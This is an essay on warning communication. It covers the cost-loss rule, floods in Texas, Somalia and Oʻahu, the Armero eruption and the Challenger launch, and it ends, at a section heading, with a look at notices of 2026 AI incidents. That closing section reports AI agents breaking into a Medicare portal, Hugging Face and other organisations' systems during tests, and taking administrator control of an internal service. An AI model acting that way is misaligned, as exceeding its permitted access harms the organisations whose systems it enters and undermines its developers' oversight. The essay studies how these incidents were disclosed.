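Probabilities also help when evacuating is harder for some people than for others. For a family that can drive to a relative's house, leaving might be a twentieth as bad as being caught in a flood, so the family should leave if the chance of a flood is above 5 per cent. For a nursing home, where moving frail patients is dangerous in itself, leaving might be 30 per cent as bad, and the threshold would then be 30 per cent. A forecaster who can only say "warning" or "no warning" has to choose one threshold for both.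 But some people who hear "10 per cent" may stay when they should leave, so warnings still need to include an instruction.

### Earlier warnings in Kerr County

The flash flood warning issued at 1:14 a.m. on 4 July 2025 was the ninth for the Guadalupe River corridor since 2020, according to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026). The previous eight had expired without mass casualties, three in the six weeks before the disaster. Those eight warnings may still have been correct, since a flash flood can cover roads without killing anyone.

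The Weather Service grades flash flood warnings by the damage it expects, and the lowest grade does not set off phone alerts. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the local forecast office gave all its flash flood warnings one of the two higher grades, "considerable" or "catastrophic". The area is prone to flash floods, and the office wanted every warning to reach phones.

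The cost-loss rule partly supports this policy, because a phone alert is a minor inconvenience and a flood without a warning can kill people. But the "considerable" grade is meant for floods that seriously threaten life, and under this policy residents could no longer use it to tell those floods from ordinary ones. Only "catastrophic" still stood out, and forecasters did not use it until 4:03 a.m. Frequent alerts may also lead more people to switch them off.

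None of this shows that residents were tired of warnings. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's responses to the ninth warning with their responses to earlier ones, or compare Kerr County with a similar place that had received fewer warnings. Many people were asleep when the warning arrived, which would have delayed them even if it had been the first.

Kerr County's emergency coordinator testified that he had not sent his own alert because the Weather Service had already issued more than a dozen with similar forecasts. He was describing alerts that seemed alike, which is a different problem from losing trust in alerts after false alarms.

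### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, at 8:07 a.m., phones across Hawaii received the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile. The state's emergency management agency had been running a drill, and an employee mistook it for a real attack and sent the alert. The agency posted a correction on social media within about 15 minutes, but it had no correction message ready and took 38 minutes to send one to phones.

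The cost-loss rule cannot justify the Hawaii alert. A forecaster who warns at a 10 per cent chance of a flood accepts about nine false alarms for every flood, to protect people when one comes. The Hawaii alert frightened people and protected nobody, because no sensor or analyst had detected a threat. An agency can prevent this kind of false alarm without becoming less likely to detect a real missile. It can require a second person to approve each alert and keep drills separate from the live system.

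The slow correction made the mistake worse. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so the correction reached phones well after any missile would have landed. If false alarms do less harm when officials explain them, as Mileti argued, agencies should prepare a cancellation message with every warning template. Nobody knows whether people in Hawaii would now be slower to take shelter, because the state has not had to send a real missile warning since.

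## Clear and timely warnings that the public still did not follow

Severe floods struck Somalia in late 2023, during an El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean that often brings heavy rain to East Africa. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international development charity, asked community leaders, displaced people living in camps and others who had been through the floods in Baidoa and Mogadishu whether they had received warnings and how they had responded. According to PreventionWeb's *Why disaster risk communication?*, nearly all of them had received warnings, through social media, radio and television. Because the warnings came through several channels, many people had probably heard them more than once. Most found the warnings timely, and much of the information clear and specific, but most still did not follow the advice.

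They gave several reasons. Some believed that only God knew what the weather would be, so forecasting it went against their religion. Others distrusted the information, feared for their safety if they left their settlement, or could not afford to do what the warnings recommended. Abdi, a 36-year-old father in Mogadishu, had thought that people who talked about coming rain were committing a sin, and had not known there was a science of weather forecasting.

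The published account omits the number of participants and how many gave each reason. The advice ranged from unplugging appliances and boiling drinking water to evacuating, and the account does not specify which parts people ignored. A family that stayed home but kept out of the floodwater may have followed the most important part.

Many families along the Juba and Shabelle rivers in Somalia may never have received a flood warning. In the International Organization for Migration's *Disaster Risk Assessment* (2024), about 90 per cent of 1,885 key informants, people who could speak for their settlements, said they had received warnings. These informants came from six districts along the rivers. The UN's World Food Programme surveyed ordinary households for its *Anticipatory Action Post-assistance Learning Report (Floods)* (2024) and found much lower figures. Of the households it had helped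 before the floods, 55 per cent had received a warning message, compared with 35 per cent of a group that got no help.

### Money, transport and somewhere to go

IOM's informants in two districts, Jowhar and Bulo Burto, reported receiving warnings three months ahead. That much lead time helps only people who can act on it. *Anticipatory action in advance of ‘wicked crises’*, by Levine, Weingärtner and colleagues, studied Somali farmers and herders after forecasters had warned of a possible drought in 2020. SPARC, the research programme behind the study, interviewed them in four rounds up to early 2022. They had few workable ways to prepare, and as far as the researchers knew, none of them was receiving aid meant to help people do so.

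Before the 2023 floods, WFP gave out $2.7 million in cash, or roughly $75 for each household it reached. In its survey, 83 per cent of the recipients had spent money on food, and only six households out of about 450 had spent any on moving somewhere safe. In group discussions, some people said they had used the cash to reach higher ground. Others said they had built temporary shelters, which the floods destroyed. A family short of food has good reason to buy food first, even if it believes the warning.

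WFP also placed four boats on the rivers and reports that they took 154,773 people to safer ground. If the boats ran every day for two months, each would have carried nearly 650 people a day, so the total may include repeat trips or people who travelled in other ways. But participants in the discussions confirmed seeing boats rescue neighbours trapped by the water. One said that communities needed to be told about the boats and that using them should cost nothing extra.

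Only 31 per cent of IOM's informants could confirm that a disaster response plan existed. People who don't know of a plan have to work out for themselves where to go when they are warned to evacuate. When IOM asked what would help people respond to a flood, 28 per cent named access to higher ground and 21 per cent named evacuation sites.

Leaving can also be more dangerous than staying. People in Baidoa and Mogadishu, where there was armed conflict, gave fear of leaving as a reason for staying. Suppose, for example, that a flood would kill one in 200 of the people who stay in a camp, and that armed men on the road would kill one in 100 of those who leave. A family that understands both risks should stay, and officials would be wrong to count it among those who ignored the warning.

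### Children and animals

Families often wait to leave until their children are with them and, according to the National Academies, until they can bring their pets. This differs from milling because the parents may already be convinced of the danger. Fetching a child from school is reasonable if the flood is three hours away, but if it is twenty minutes away, the trip could kill the parent while the child is safe in a building on a hill.

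A warning can help here by including the hazard's arrival time and, if the school has moved the children, their location. But the school must have agreed on that location beforehand, and parents must trust the arrangement enough not to drive there anyway.

Many rural families depend on their animals for income. WFP reports that 70 per cent of the people it evacuated also had livestock moved to safety. A herder who leaves his goats behind may survive the flood but have no way to feed his family afterwards. He could still be wrong to stay, because his life matters more than the goats, but repeating the warning won't protect the animals. A boat that takes animals, or a pen on high ground, would remove his reason for staying.

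### Distrust and past experience

People told BBC Media Action that distrust was one reason they did not follow warnings, yet 95 per cent of IOM's informants called the warnings reliable. The two groups lived in different places. IOM's informants spoke for their settlements, so they probably dealt with aid agencies and officials more often than their neighbours did, and may have trusted the agencies more as a result. It is also easier to call a warning reliable after the flood has come than to rely on it beforehand.

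Residents who have had bad dealings with the authorities, and who can't check a forecast themselves, have some reason to doubt them. But if the forecast is right, that doubt can be fatal.

The religious objection may be easier to meet than it looks. Abdi explained this partly by saying he did not know how forecasts worked, which a radio programme could teach in the dry season. Where a flood comes down a river, officials could also report what has already happened, for example that the water has risen two metres at a town upstream. Listeners who object to predictions of rain might accept a measured river level. Nobody seems to have tested this in Somalia.

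Experience of earlier floods can also mislead people. Someone whose house stayed dry last time has evidence that it is safe, but only from a flood of that size. A message can address this by saying that the water will come a metre above the mark it left last time. After the 2023 floods, IOM found in another survey that 57 per cent of respondents had not used their past experience to prepare, though their families had been driven from their area four times on average. Some of them may have known what to expect but lacked the means to prepare.

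### When nobody else moves

People also look at what others are doing. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had male students fill in a questionnaire in a small room at Columbia University. The researchers then let smoke in through a vent in the wall and waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

| People in the room | Reports of the smoke |
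|---|---|
| One student | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two of the researchers' assistants, who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | At least one report in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If students in groups had been as likely to report the smoke as students alone, at least one student would have reported it in 98 per cent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who had not reported it said afterwards that they had decided it was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each saw that the others looked calm and took this as evidence that there was no fire. In the groups of three, the others were calm partly because they were drawing the same conclusion.

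The samples were tiny, and the students received no warning, only smoke, which is an ambiguous environmental cue. The experiment therefore shows that other people's calm can lead someone to misread an unclear situation as safe. It did not test whether students would have stayed in their seats if a voice had told them that the building was on fire and they should leave.

Later research fits that reading. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were generally less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these more quickly. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine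 out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present. Both studies are mainly about helping someone else, so they are weaker evidence about how people act when they are in danger themselves.

*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022) tested what happens when people can pass information to one another. Groups of about 15 people played an online game for money. Each player began a round with $1 and could pay 50 cents to leave. Anyone still there when a "disaster" struck lost everything. Players who escaped the disaster also earned 5 cents for every other player who had made the right choice. One player in each group, the informant, knew whether a disaster was coming. The others knew that somebody had this information but not who. In some groups the players could not communicate, while in others they could press a "safe" or "danger"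 button that their contacts would see.

| First round | Left when a disaster was coming | Left when none was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Players on their own | 23% | 23% |
| Players with fixed contacts | 21% | 8% |
| Players who could change contacts after each round | 19% | 11% |

About four in five players failed to leave in time, whether or not they could communicate. False "safe" signals outnumbered true warnings throughout the first round. Shirado concludes that communication reduced necessary evacuations as well as needless ones, but the rates of timely evacuation (23, 21 and 19 per cent) did not differ significantly. In the first round, communication clearly reduced needless evacuations. Players with fixed contacts were two and a half times as likely to leave when the danger was real as when it was not, while players on their own left at about the same rate either way.

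Staying was not obviously a mistake in this game. Without the 5-cent bonuses, leaving would have paid off only if the chance of a disaster was above 50 per cent. Disasters struck in exactly half the rounds, and Shirado told uninformed players only that one "may or may not strike". The bonuses made leaving somewhat more worthwhile, since players caught in a disaster lost those too. In a real flood, where staying can be fatal and leaving may mean losing a night's sleep, leaving makes sense at a far lower chance of disaster. However, in earlier experiments with the game, changing the price of leaving made no significant difference, so players were probably not weighing the odds very closely.

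Players improved with practice. Over four rounds, the share who left before a disaster rose by 22 percentage points among players on their own, 33 among those with fixed contacts and 47 among those who could change contacts. Players hit by a disaster in the first round were also more likely to leave in the second, at least in the groups that could communicate. When players could choose whom to follow, they favoured people who had been right, so more of them came to listen to the informant. Choosing contacts helped less when Shirado picked a new informant every round. Newcomers placed in exact copies of the finished networks did no better than other beginners, even though the informant was at the centre.

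The players had a new disaster to learn from every few minutes, and a wrong choice cost them a dollar, but residents below a dam may have only one in a lifetime. They cannot learn whom to trust by trial and error during the emergency, so they have to rely on what they knew about the source beforehand.

### What a better message can repair

Officials can use the message to tell people what they do not know, such as where the high ground is, how much higher the water will be than last time, and that boats are free and take animals. They can also counter the effect of calm neighbours by telling people not to wait for others to move. If most of the next street has already left, saying so may persuade some people to follow.

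Trust takes longer to build. PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?* advises building it through regular two-way communication before a hazard strikes, because nobody can do so in the middle of a crisis. Shirado's results are consistent with this, although they come from a game with strangers, which is very different from a camp in Baidoa.

Clearer wording cannot provide the bus fare, safe road or place to sleep that people may need to follow a warning. In 2026, with forecasters again expecting El Niño rains, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) asked governments and aid agencies to update evacuation plans, prepare safe places on higher ground and agree on financing before the rainy season. Researchers quoted in Cardiff University's *Urgent action is needed to protect Somalia* also called for money before the floods arrive, and for the staff, supplies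 and cash systems to deliver help.

Warning people costs much less than giving them this kind of help. In a later Somali flood season, WFP and its partners sent warnings to almost 1.9 million people and gave cash to 79,512, or about one person for every 24 they warned. Many of the others may not have needed to leave, or may have been able to pay for it themselves.

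## Warnings to officials and organisations

A household that receives a flood warning decides for itself and bears the burden of leaving, while a mayor, camp director or launch manager decides for other people. Officials who order an evacuation may have to find shelters, face complaints from businesses and answer for the order if nothing happens. They also tend to share the decision. According to Mileti and Peek, the organisation that first hears of a danger must decide whom else to involve in assessing it. Sorensen and Mileti reviewed 39 historical accounts for *Decision-making uncertainties in emergency warning system organizations* (1987) and found 19 categories of uncertainty that affect such decisions.

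Officials who fear blame may hold back a warning that the public would want. Under the cost-loss rule, a household that would lose 20 times the cost of leaving should want a warning whenever the chance of a flood is above 5 per cent. Suppose an official would suffer 1 unit of blame for a false alarm and 4 for a flood without a warning. An official who cared only about blame would warn when 4p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance of a flood, so the threshold would be 20 per cent. If four agencies would split the blame for a missed flood equally, but whoever gave the order would answer alone for a false alarm, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Few officials think only of blame, but it still gives them a reason to wait.

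### Camp Mystic, July 2025

At Camp Mystic, on the South Fork of the Guadalupe River, the flood killed 25 campers, two counsellors and the co-executive director, Dick Eastland. Investigators reconstructed the night from interviews, photographs and phone data for the Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

The 1:14 a.m. warning predicted life-threatening flooding in Hunt, the nearest community. Eastland was awake and checking radar and a rain gauge on his phone. The night watchman knew of the warning by 1:20, and several counsellors had also received it, but no camp procedure required anyone to act on it. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, reported that Eastland called his son Edward for help shortly after 3 a.m., but the investigators' timeline includes an earlier call, at 1:45. Eastland wanted help moving boats and other waterfront equipment.

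At about 2:30, two teenage counsellors disobeyed the instruction to stay in their cabins and ran through the storm to report that water was coming in. Eastland and his son drove back with them, decided the water was running off the hill behind the cabins, and told them to soak it up with towels. Shortly before 3:00, the gate guard radioed that her building was flooding, and Eastland began to evacuate the cabins nearest the river.

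The investigators concluded that all the campers could still have walked to higher ground at that point, since there was only about an inch of water on the road. Nobody used the camp's public address system. At least 39 adults, besides the counsellors living with the campers, were on the same side of a flooded creek as the cabins, but nobody had given them a role. Instead, three men began moving the girls a few cabins at a time in their own vehicles. By the third trip the water was too deep. The river carried off Eastland's car, very likely with everyone from one cabin inside.

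Camp Mystic's emergency instructions fitted on one page. In a fire, campers in the low-lying cabins were to leave at once and gather at the flagpole. In a flood, they were to stay inside, on the grounds that all the cabins stood in "high, safe locations". Texas required camps to have a written evacuation procedure for every occupied building, but a state inspector passed the camp's plans two days before the flood. Inspectors at the time checked that a plan existed but did not approve its contents.

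Repeated false alarms probably do not explain the delay. Between October 2007 and 1 July 2025, the Weather Service issued only two flash flood warnings that covered the camp in June, July or August. Eastland died, so he cannot be asked how he interpreted the third warning, but his actions suggest he thought the river threatened the boats and not the cabins. Edward Eastland had never seen floodwater reach the cabins, and a lifetime of smaller floods may have misled both men.

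Moving children during a flood is also dangerous. In 1987, ten campers from another camp drowned after rising water caught their bus during an evacuation. Their deaths are a strong reason to avoid vehicles and leave early, and the camp had more than an hour and a half to do so.

### Honolulu, March 2026

On the night of 19 March 2026, a storm flooded Waialua and Haleʻiwa on the North Shore of Oʻahu. City officials had much vaguer information than Eastland did. An afternoon forecast predicted about a quarter of an inch of rain, and that evening the mayor was told to expect two or three inches. Forecasters said they were unusually uncertain, partly because a radar on a neighbouring island had been broken for a week. Around ten inches fell in two or three hours.

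One instrument did show what was happening. The times and levels below come from Civil Beat's *Flying Blind* (2026).

| Time | Stream gauge above Waialua | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| 8:25 p.m. | Up 2 feet in two hours | Emergency centre not yet open |
| About 11:00 | 24 feet | Flash flood warning for northern Oʻahu |
| 11:40 | 28 feet, the flood level | Weather Service warns phones of life-threatening flooding |
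| 11:50 | 29.3 feet | None |
| 1:00 a.m. | 34.93 feet, the last reading | None |
| 2:22 | No data | City warns that emergency vehicles may be delayed and discusses evacuation |
| 3:42 | No data | City advises people to leave if they can |
| About 5:30 | No data | Evacuation order |

Six days earlier, officials had evacuated Otake Camp, the neighbourhood beside the gauge, when the water reached 29 feet. This time they did not evacuate at that level. Randal Collins, who directed the city's emergency management, said that Otake Camp often floods and that his team was watching the reservoirs, where a dam failure could have killed thousands. Nobody was watching the gauge at 8:25 p.m. because his staff were off duty. Collins told the city council that the gauge does not automatically alert anyone when the water rises.

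By the time officials discussed evacuation, they feared that an order would send people driving into the flood in the dark. That fear was reasonable at 2:22 a.m. An Uber driver interviewed for Civil Beat's *Oʻahu rescuers used paddleboards and kayaks, Jet Skis and backhoes* (2026) had been trying since midnight to reach her family in Waialua and found both bridges closed. But the roads had been open earlier in the evening, so officials lost the safest option by waiting for clearer information. They could still have told people to go upstairs or onto a roof, but they did not do so until 3:42 a.m.

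No one died, according to the mayor. Neighbours with backhoes, surfboards and Jet Skis rescued many people.

Afterwards, the city's managing director, Mike Formby, told the council that officials who order an evacuation know that others, including the company that owns the dam, will call it premature (Civil Beat, 2026). Council members were angry that the city had acted too late. On 10 April the city ordered another evacuation when the stream was lower than it had been for the earlier ones, and the level soon fell (Civil Beat, 2026). Officials may have lowered their threshold because of the criticism, but we can't tell from a single order.

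### Armero, November 1985

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, had shown signs of unrest for a year before it erupted on 13 November 1985. The eruption melted part of the ice and sent mudflows down the valleys. They killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero.

In October, Colombia's geological institute had released a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of mudflows, and a mudflow had devastated the same site in 1845. On the afternoon of 13 November, a first explosion dropped ash on the town. Regional officials discussed evacuation, but residents were advised to stay calm and no effective order reached them. They could have walked to higher ground between the start of the main eruption, shortly after 9 p.m., and the arrival of the mud at about 11:30.

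The warnings clearly identified the place in danger but could not include a date. Officials who acted on the map in October would have had to house nearly 30,000 people elsewhere for weeks, months or possibly years. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) concluded that the authorities were unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. They put off the decision until the last moment, when it depended on communications that failed.

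Officials could have taken the less disruptive option of leaving people in their homes and planning for everyone to walk uphill as soon as an eruption began. The mud took more than two hours to arrive, so this could have saved most of the townspeople if someone had been watching the volcano and had a reliable way to wake them.

### Challenger, January 1986

The warning before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger was the most explicit of the four. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff in the cold to stop hot gas from escaping. They wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, after which they had found the worst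 leakage.

NASA managers challenged the evidence, and one complained about being given new launch criteria on the eve of a launch. Gas had also leaked on one of the warmest flights, so the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The air temperature the next morning was about 36°F (2°C). A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

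Thiokol staff later testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to show that it would fail. Demanding proof of danger amounts to postponing a launch only when the probability of failure is near 100 per cent. Waiting for a warmer day would have cost money and caused embarrassment, but a failure could kill the crew, so the cost-loss rule would have set a far lower threshold.

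Responsibility for the launch was also divided, and the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers (1986) found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard of the engineers' objections. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal because earlier flights had survived it.

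### Dismissed experts, or signals lost in noise

Clarke and Eddy (2017), two former US national security officials, think that sound expert warnings fail for recognisable reasons. In *Warnings* they call the experts who give such warnings Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They studied disasters that an expert had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and listed about two dozen factors concerning the warning, the decision-makers, the expert and the critics. For example, decision-makers discount a danger that has never occurred, or each assumes that someone else is responsible.

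Wohlstetter (1962) is more forgiving of the people who missed the signs. In *Pearl Harbor*, a study of the Japanese attack of December 1941, she distinguishes signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, which is the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had many signals of an attack, but they also had evidence pointing to other targets. On 27 November Washington sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning", and the navy's version named places in South-East Asia as likely targets. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage. The signals look obvious in hindsight because people now know which information mattered.

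Honolulu fits Wohlstetter's account fairly well. After the flood, everyone could see that the stream gauge had been the reading to watch, but that night it competed for attention with reservoir levels, rain reports and a reassuring forecast. Her account explains much less about Camp Mystic, where a rare warning named the nearest community, or Thiokol, where the engineers had already picked out the signal and explained it to the people who could act.

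Clarke and Eddy's factors fit all four cases in some way. Several bodies shared responsibility in Honolulu, Armero and the Challenger launch, and at Camp Mystic, Edward Eastland faced a kind of flood he had never seen there. But a long list of factors will fit almost any decision. If 24 factors each occurred independently in a fifth of all decisions, good and bad, an average decision would show about five of them, and 99.5 per cent of decisions would show at least one. Finding several of them after a disaster therefore proves little unless they are less common in good decisions.

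### The warnings that nobody collects

Both books and the four cases here start from disasters. People investigate an ignored warning when the danger arrives and usually forget it otherwise. Volcanoes provide examples of the other possible outcomes.

| | Disaster followed | No disaster followed |
|---|---|---|
| Officials acted | Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991: evacuation saved at least 5,000 lives, by scientists' estimate | La Soufrière, Guadeloupe, 1976: more than 70,000 people left for months, and no major eruption came |
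| Officials did not act | Armero, 1985 | Seldom recorded |

Suppose officials ignore 100 expert warnings and disaster follows four of them. Three of the four experts who were right had an abrasive manner, as did 72 of the 96 who were wrong. The share is 75 per cent in both groups, so an abrasive manner doesn't help officials tell which experts deserve a hearing. A writer who starts from disasters and looks for earlier warnings will find only the four experts who were right, and may conclude that nobody listened to them because most were abrasive.

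Selection bias undermines the claim that ignored experts are usually right, but officials can still be wrong to ignore experts who are usually mistaken. For example, a 4 per cent chance of disaster is too high to ignore if the loss would be more than 25 times the cost of acting.

The Challenger engineers made the same kind of error with their own data. Discussion that evening centred on the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. When the Rogers commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all 4 flights below 66°F and on 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The engineers could have made a much stronger case for waiting by including the warm flights without damage.

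To correct for selection bias in studies of warnings, researchers need a list of warnings made before anyone knows the outcome. They could take every notice that one agency received over ten years, judge how specific and well supported each was without knowing what happened next, and then compare those judgements with the outcomes. A volume from the US Geological Survey (USGS) includes Gori and Shearer's chronology of hazard warnings from 1976 to 1986. It also covers the response to a warning of volcanic hazards at Long Valley, California, where USGS issued a notice in 1982. No eruption followed, and many residents blamed the notice for damaging tourism and property prices. Officials deciding whether to act on the next notice should know about this case, which a book about ignored warnings would have no reason to include.

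In the second half of *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy profile people whose predictions had not yet come true or failed, including a journalist who feared a pandemic three years before one began. However, the list is short and most of the predictions have no deadline, so nobody can yet calculate a success rate.

The evidence for some decisions already exists. If Honolulu's gauge records go back far enough, the city can count how often the stream has risen 2 feet in two hours and how often a serious flood followed. The count would include rises that everyone has forgotten.

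### Deciding in advance

If officials agree beforehand on a rule such as "evacuate when the stream reaches 29 feet", they don't have to argue during the emergency about whether the evidence is good enough, and a deputy can apply the rule at 3 a.m. An official who follows an agreed rule can also defend a false alarm more easily than one who relied on personal judgement. Before the Pinatubo eruption, scientists used numbered alert levels to show how soon an eruption might come, and officials linked evacuations to those levels.

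Camp Mystic could, with little disruption, have sent the girls in the low cabins uphill on foot at every flash flood warning that covered the camp. They would have had to go only twice in nearly 18 years of summers before the 2025 flood. Walking in a thunderstorm carries some risk of lightning, but staying was much more dangerous. The rule would have been less attractive before October 2007, when the Weather Service still issued warnings for whole counties. The investigators counted 34 flash flood warnings in the camp seasons from 2002 to 2007.

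A trigger for emergency action needs a named person on duty, a deputy and a required action. Kerr County's 2020 emergency plan had a trigger for flash floods, but it had no effect. Under the plan, a flash flood warning called for "High Readiness", which "may include" evacuating low-lying areas. That wording left the decision to officials, and none was available to make it. The emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, the county judge was away, and no delegate was on watch, although the plan named the fire marshal as next in line. No county representative is known to have joined the state's planning call the previous morning.

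The trigger level also has to be right. In Honolulu the stream passed 29 feet at about 11:50 p.m., and a main road in Waialua was flooding by 12:30. A rule set at 29 feet would have given residents 40 minutes at most, in the dark, with the bridges closing. A rule based on the 2-foot rise at 8:25 p.m. would have given them about four hours, but it would also have caused more false alarms. Either rule would have required an automatic alarm or someone watching the gauge.

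A badly chosen rule can give people a reason to reject a correct warning. NASA's written launch criteria allowed launches in air as cold as 31°F, and managers treated the engineers' limit of 53°F as an attempt to change the rules at the last minute. Organisations therefore need a way to stop when someone sees a danger that the rules do not cover. For example, they could let any senior engineer postpone a launch by a day, and require managers who want to go ahead to show that it is safe.

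After the Guadalupe flood, Texas required camps to train staff in their emergency plans every year, to submit the plans for state approval, and to have a weather radio and a public address system that works without the internet. The state also banned most cabins in floodplains, which protects campers even if everyone sleeps through the warning. Counsellors at Camp Mystic had handed in their phones and had no radios, so those who first saw water in the cabins had to run through the storm to tell someone who could order an evacuation. According to KSAT, lawmakers acknowledged this as a remaining gap and promised to close it in the session that begins in January 2027.

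## The criteria applied to notices of AI incidents

An incident notice is a message from an AI developer or an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Of all messages about AI, it is the most like an emergency warning, because something has happened to particular people and they can usually do something about it. Some incidents involve AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps, such as searching the web, running code and logging in to accounts. In 2026, agents from several companies got into computer systems without permission.

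A flood warning has to arrive before the flood, but a notice about a break-in normally goes out after the break-in is over. The notice can still prevent further harm, such as someone using a stolen password or a second intruder finding the same security hole. Nobody knows when that will happen, so lead time can't be calculated, and the risk grows with each day that passes without a notice.

### Three incidents and their notices

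In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. In July agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests.

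The Medicare dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government documents, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges as a timeline. The other dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

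| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Developer found out | By 12 August | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told the affected party | 10 September | 20 July | 27 July, but could not reach one of the three |
| Public notice | 24 September, by the prime minister | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July |
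| Action requested or offered | OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence | Hugging Face asked users to replace access tokens and check their accounts | Anthropic asked other AI developers to review their own tests |

The Medicare delay was 83 days in either country's time. Australian politicians and newspapers have usually put it at 84, which counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

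Google confirmed in September that it had an incident in May. The gap of about four months does not show whether Google was slow to notice the incident or slow to tell anyone. *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, makes the same distinction about OpenAI, which had discovered some incidents late and chosen not to disclose others.

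### Noticing late and telling late

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done to the Medicare portal, and at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Anthropic took longer to notice its earliest breach, finding it 12 to 16 weeks after the event, but sent notices three days later, with a weekend in between. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection.

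The two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected anything either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Hugging Face was the exception, because it caught the attack itself. It published a notice four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data.

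OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner, since it received two alerts in the two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Staff shut down and rebuilt the service, then resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

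Like the stream gauge in Honolulu, the alerts provided information that no rule required anyone to act on. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so these may look clearer now than they did then. OpenAI now plans rules of the kind that would have helped on 27 June, defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test.

After Hugging Face was attacked, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records and found the other incidents in the table. So OpenAI's public notice of 21 July also served as a warning to other developers. Anthropic began its review two days later and went through 141,006 test runs. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, three more organisations might still not know that anyone had been in their systems.

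### Twelve days after the email

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours later. They started to verify the vulnerability on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The agency then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting.

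The agency was responsible for some of this delay. Nobody watched its inbox at night, which made it unsuitable for urgent news, and nine days is a long time for a government to take to learn that a foreign company's software has entered one of its systems. But OpenAI chose to use that address after having four weeks to find a better one.

The wording probably slowed things down too. Information Age reports that the email was about a "security vulnerability". It explained what the model had done and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody might exploit, and an inbox for tip-offs receives reports of those from strangers, some of them wrong. Staff naturally checked first whether the weakness was real. A message that began as follows would have been harder to treat as routine:

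"An OpenAI agent entered your Medicare statistics server on 19 June without permission and read files that are not public. Others may be able to get in the same way. Please restrict access to the server now, keep its logs, and call our duty officer on this number at any hour."

These lines contain the five items the National Academies recommend for a public warning. They leave out how the agent got in, which the agency's engineers need to know but the person opening the inbox does not.

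### Could other recipients tell what to do?

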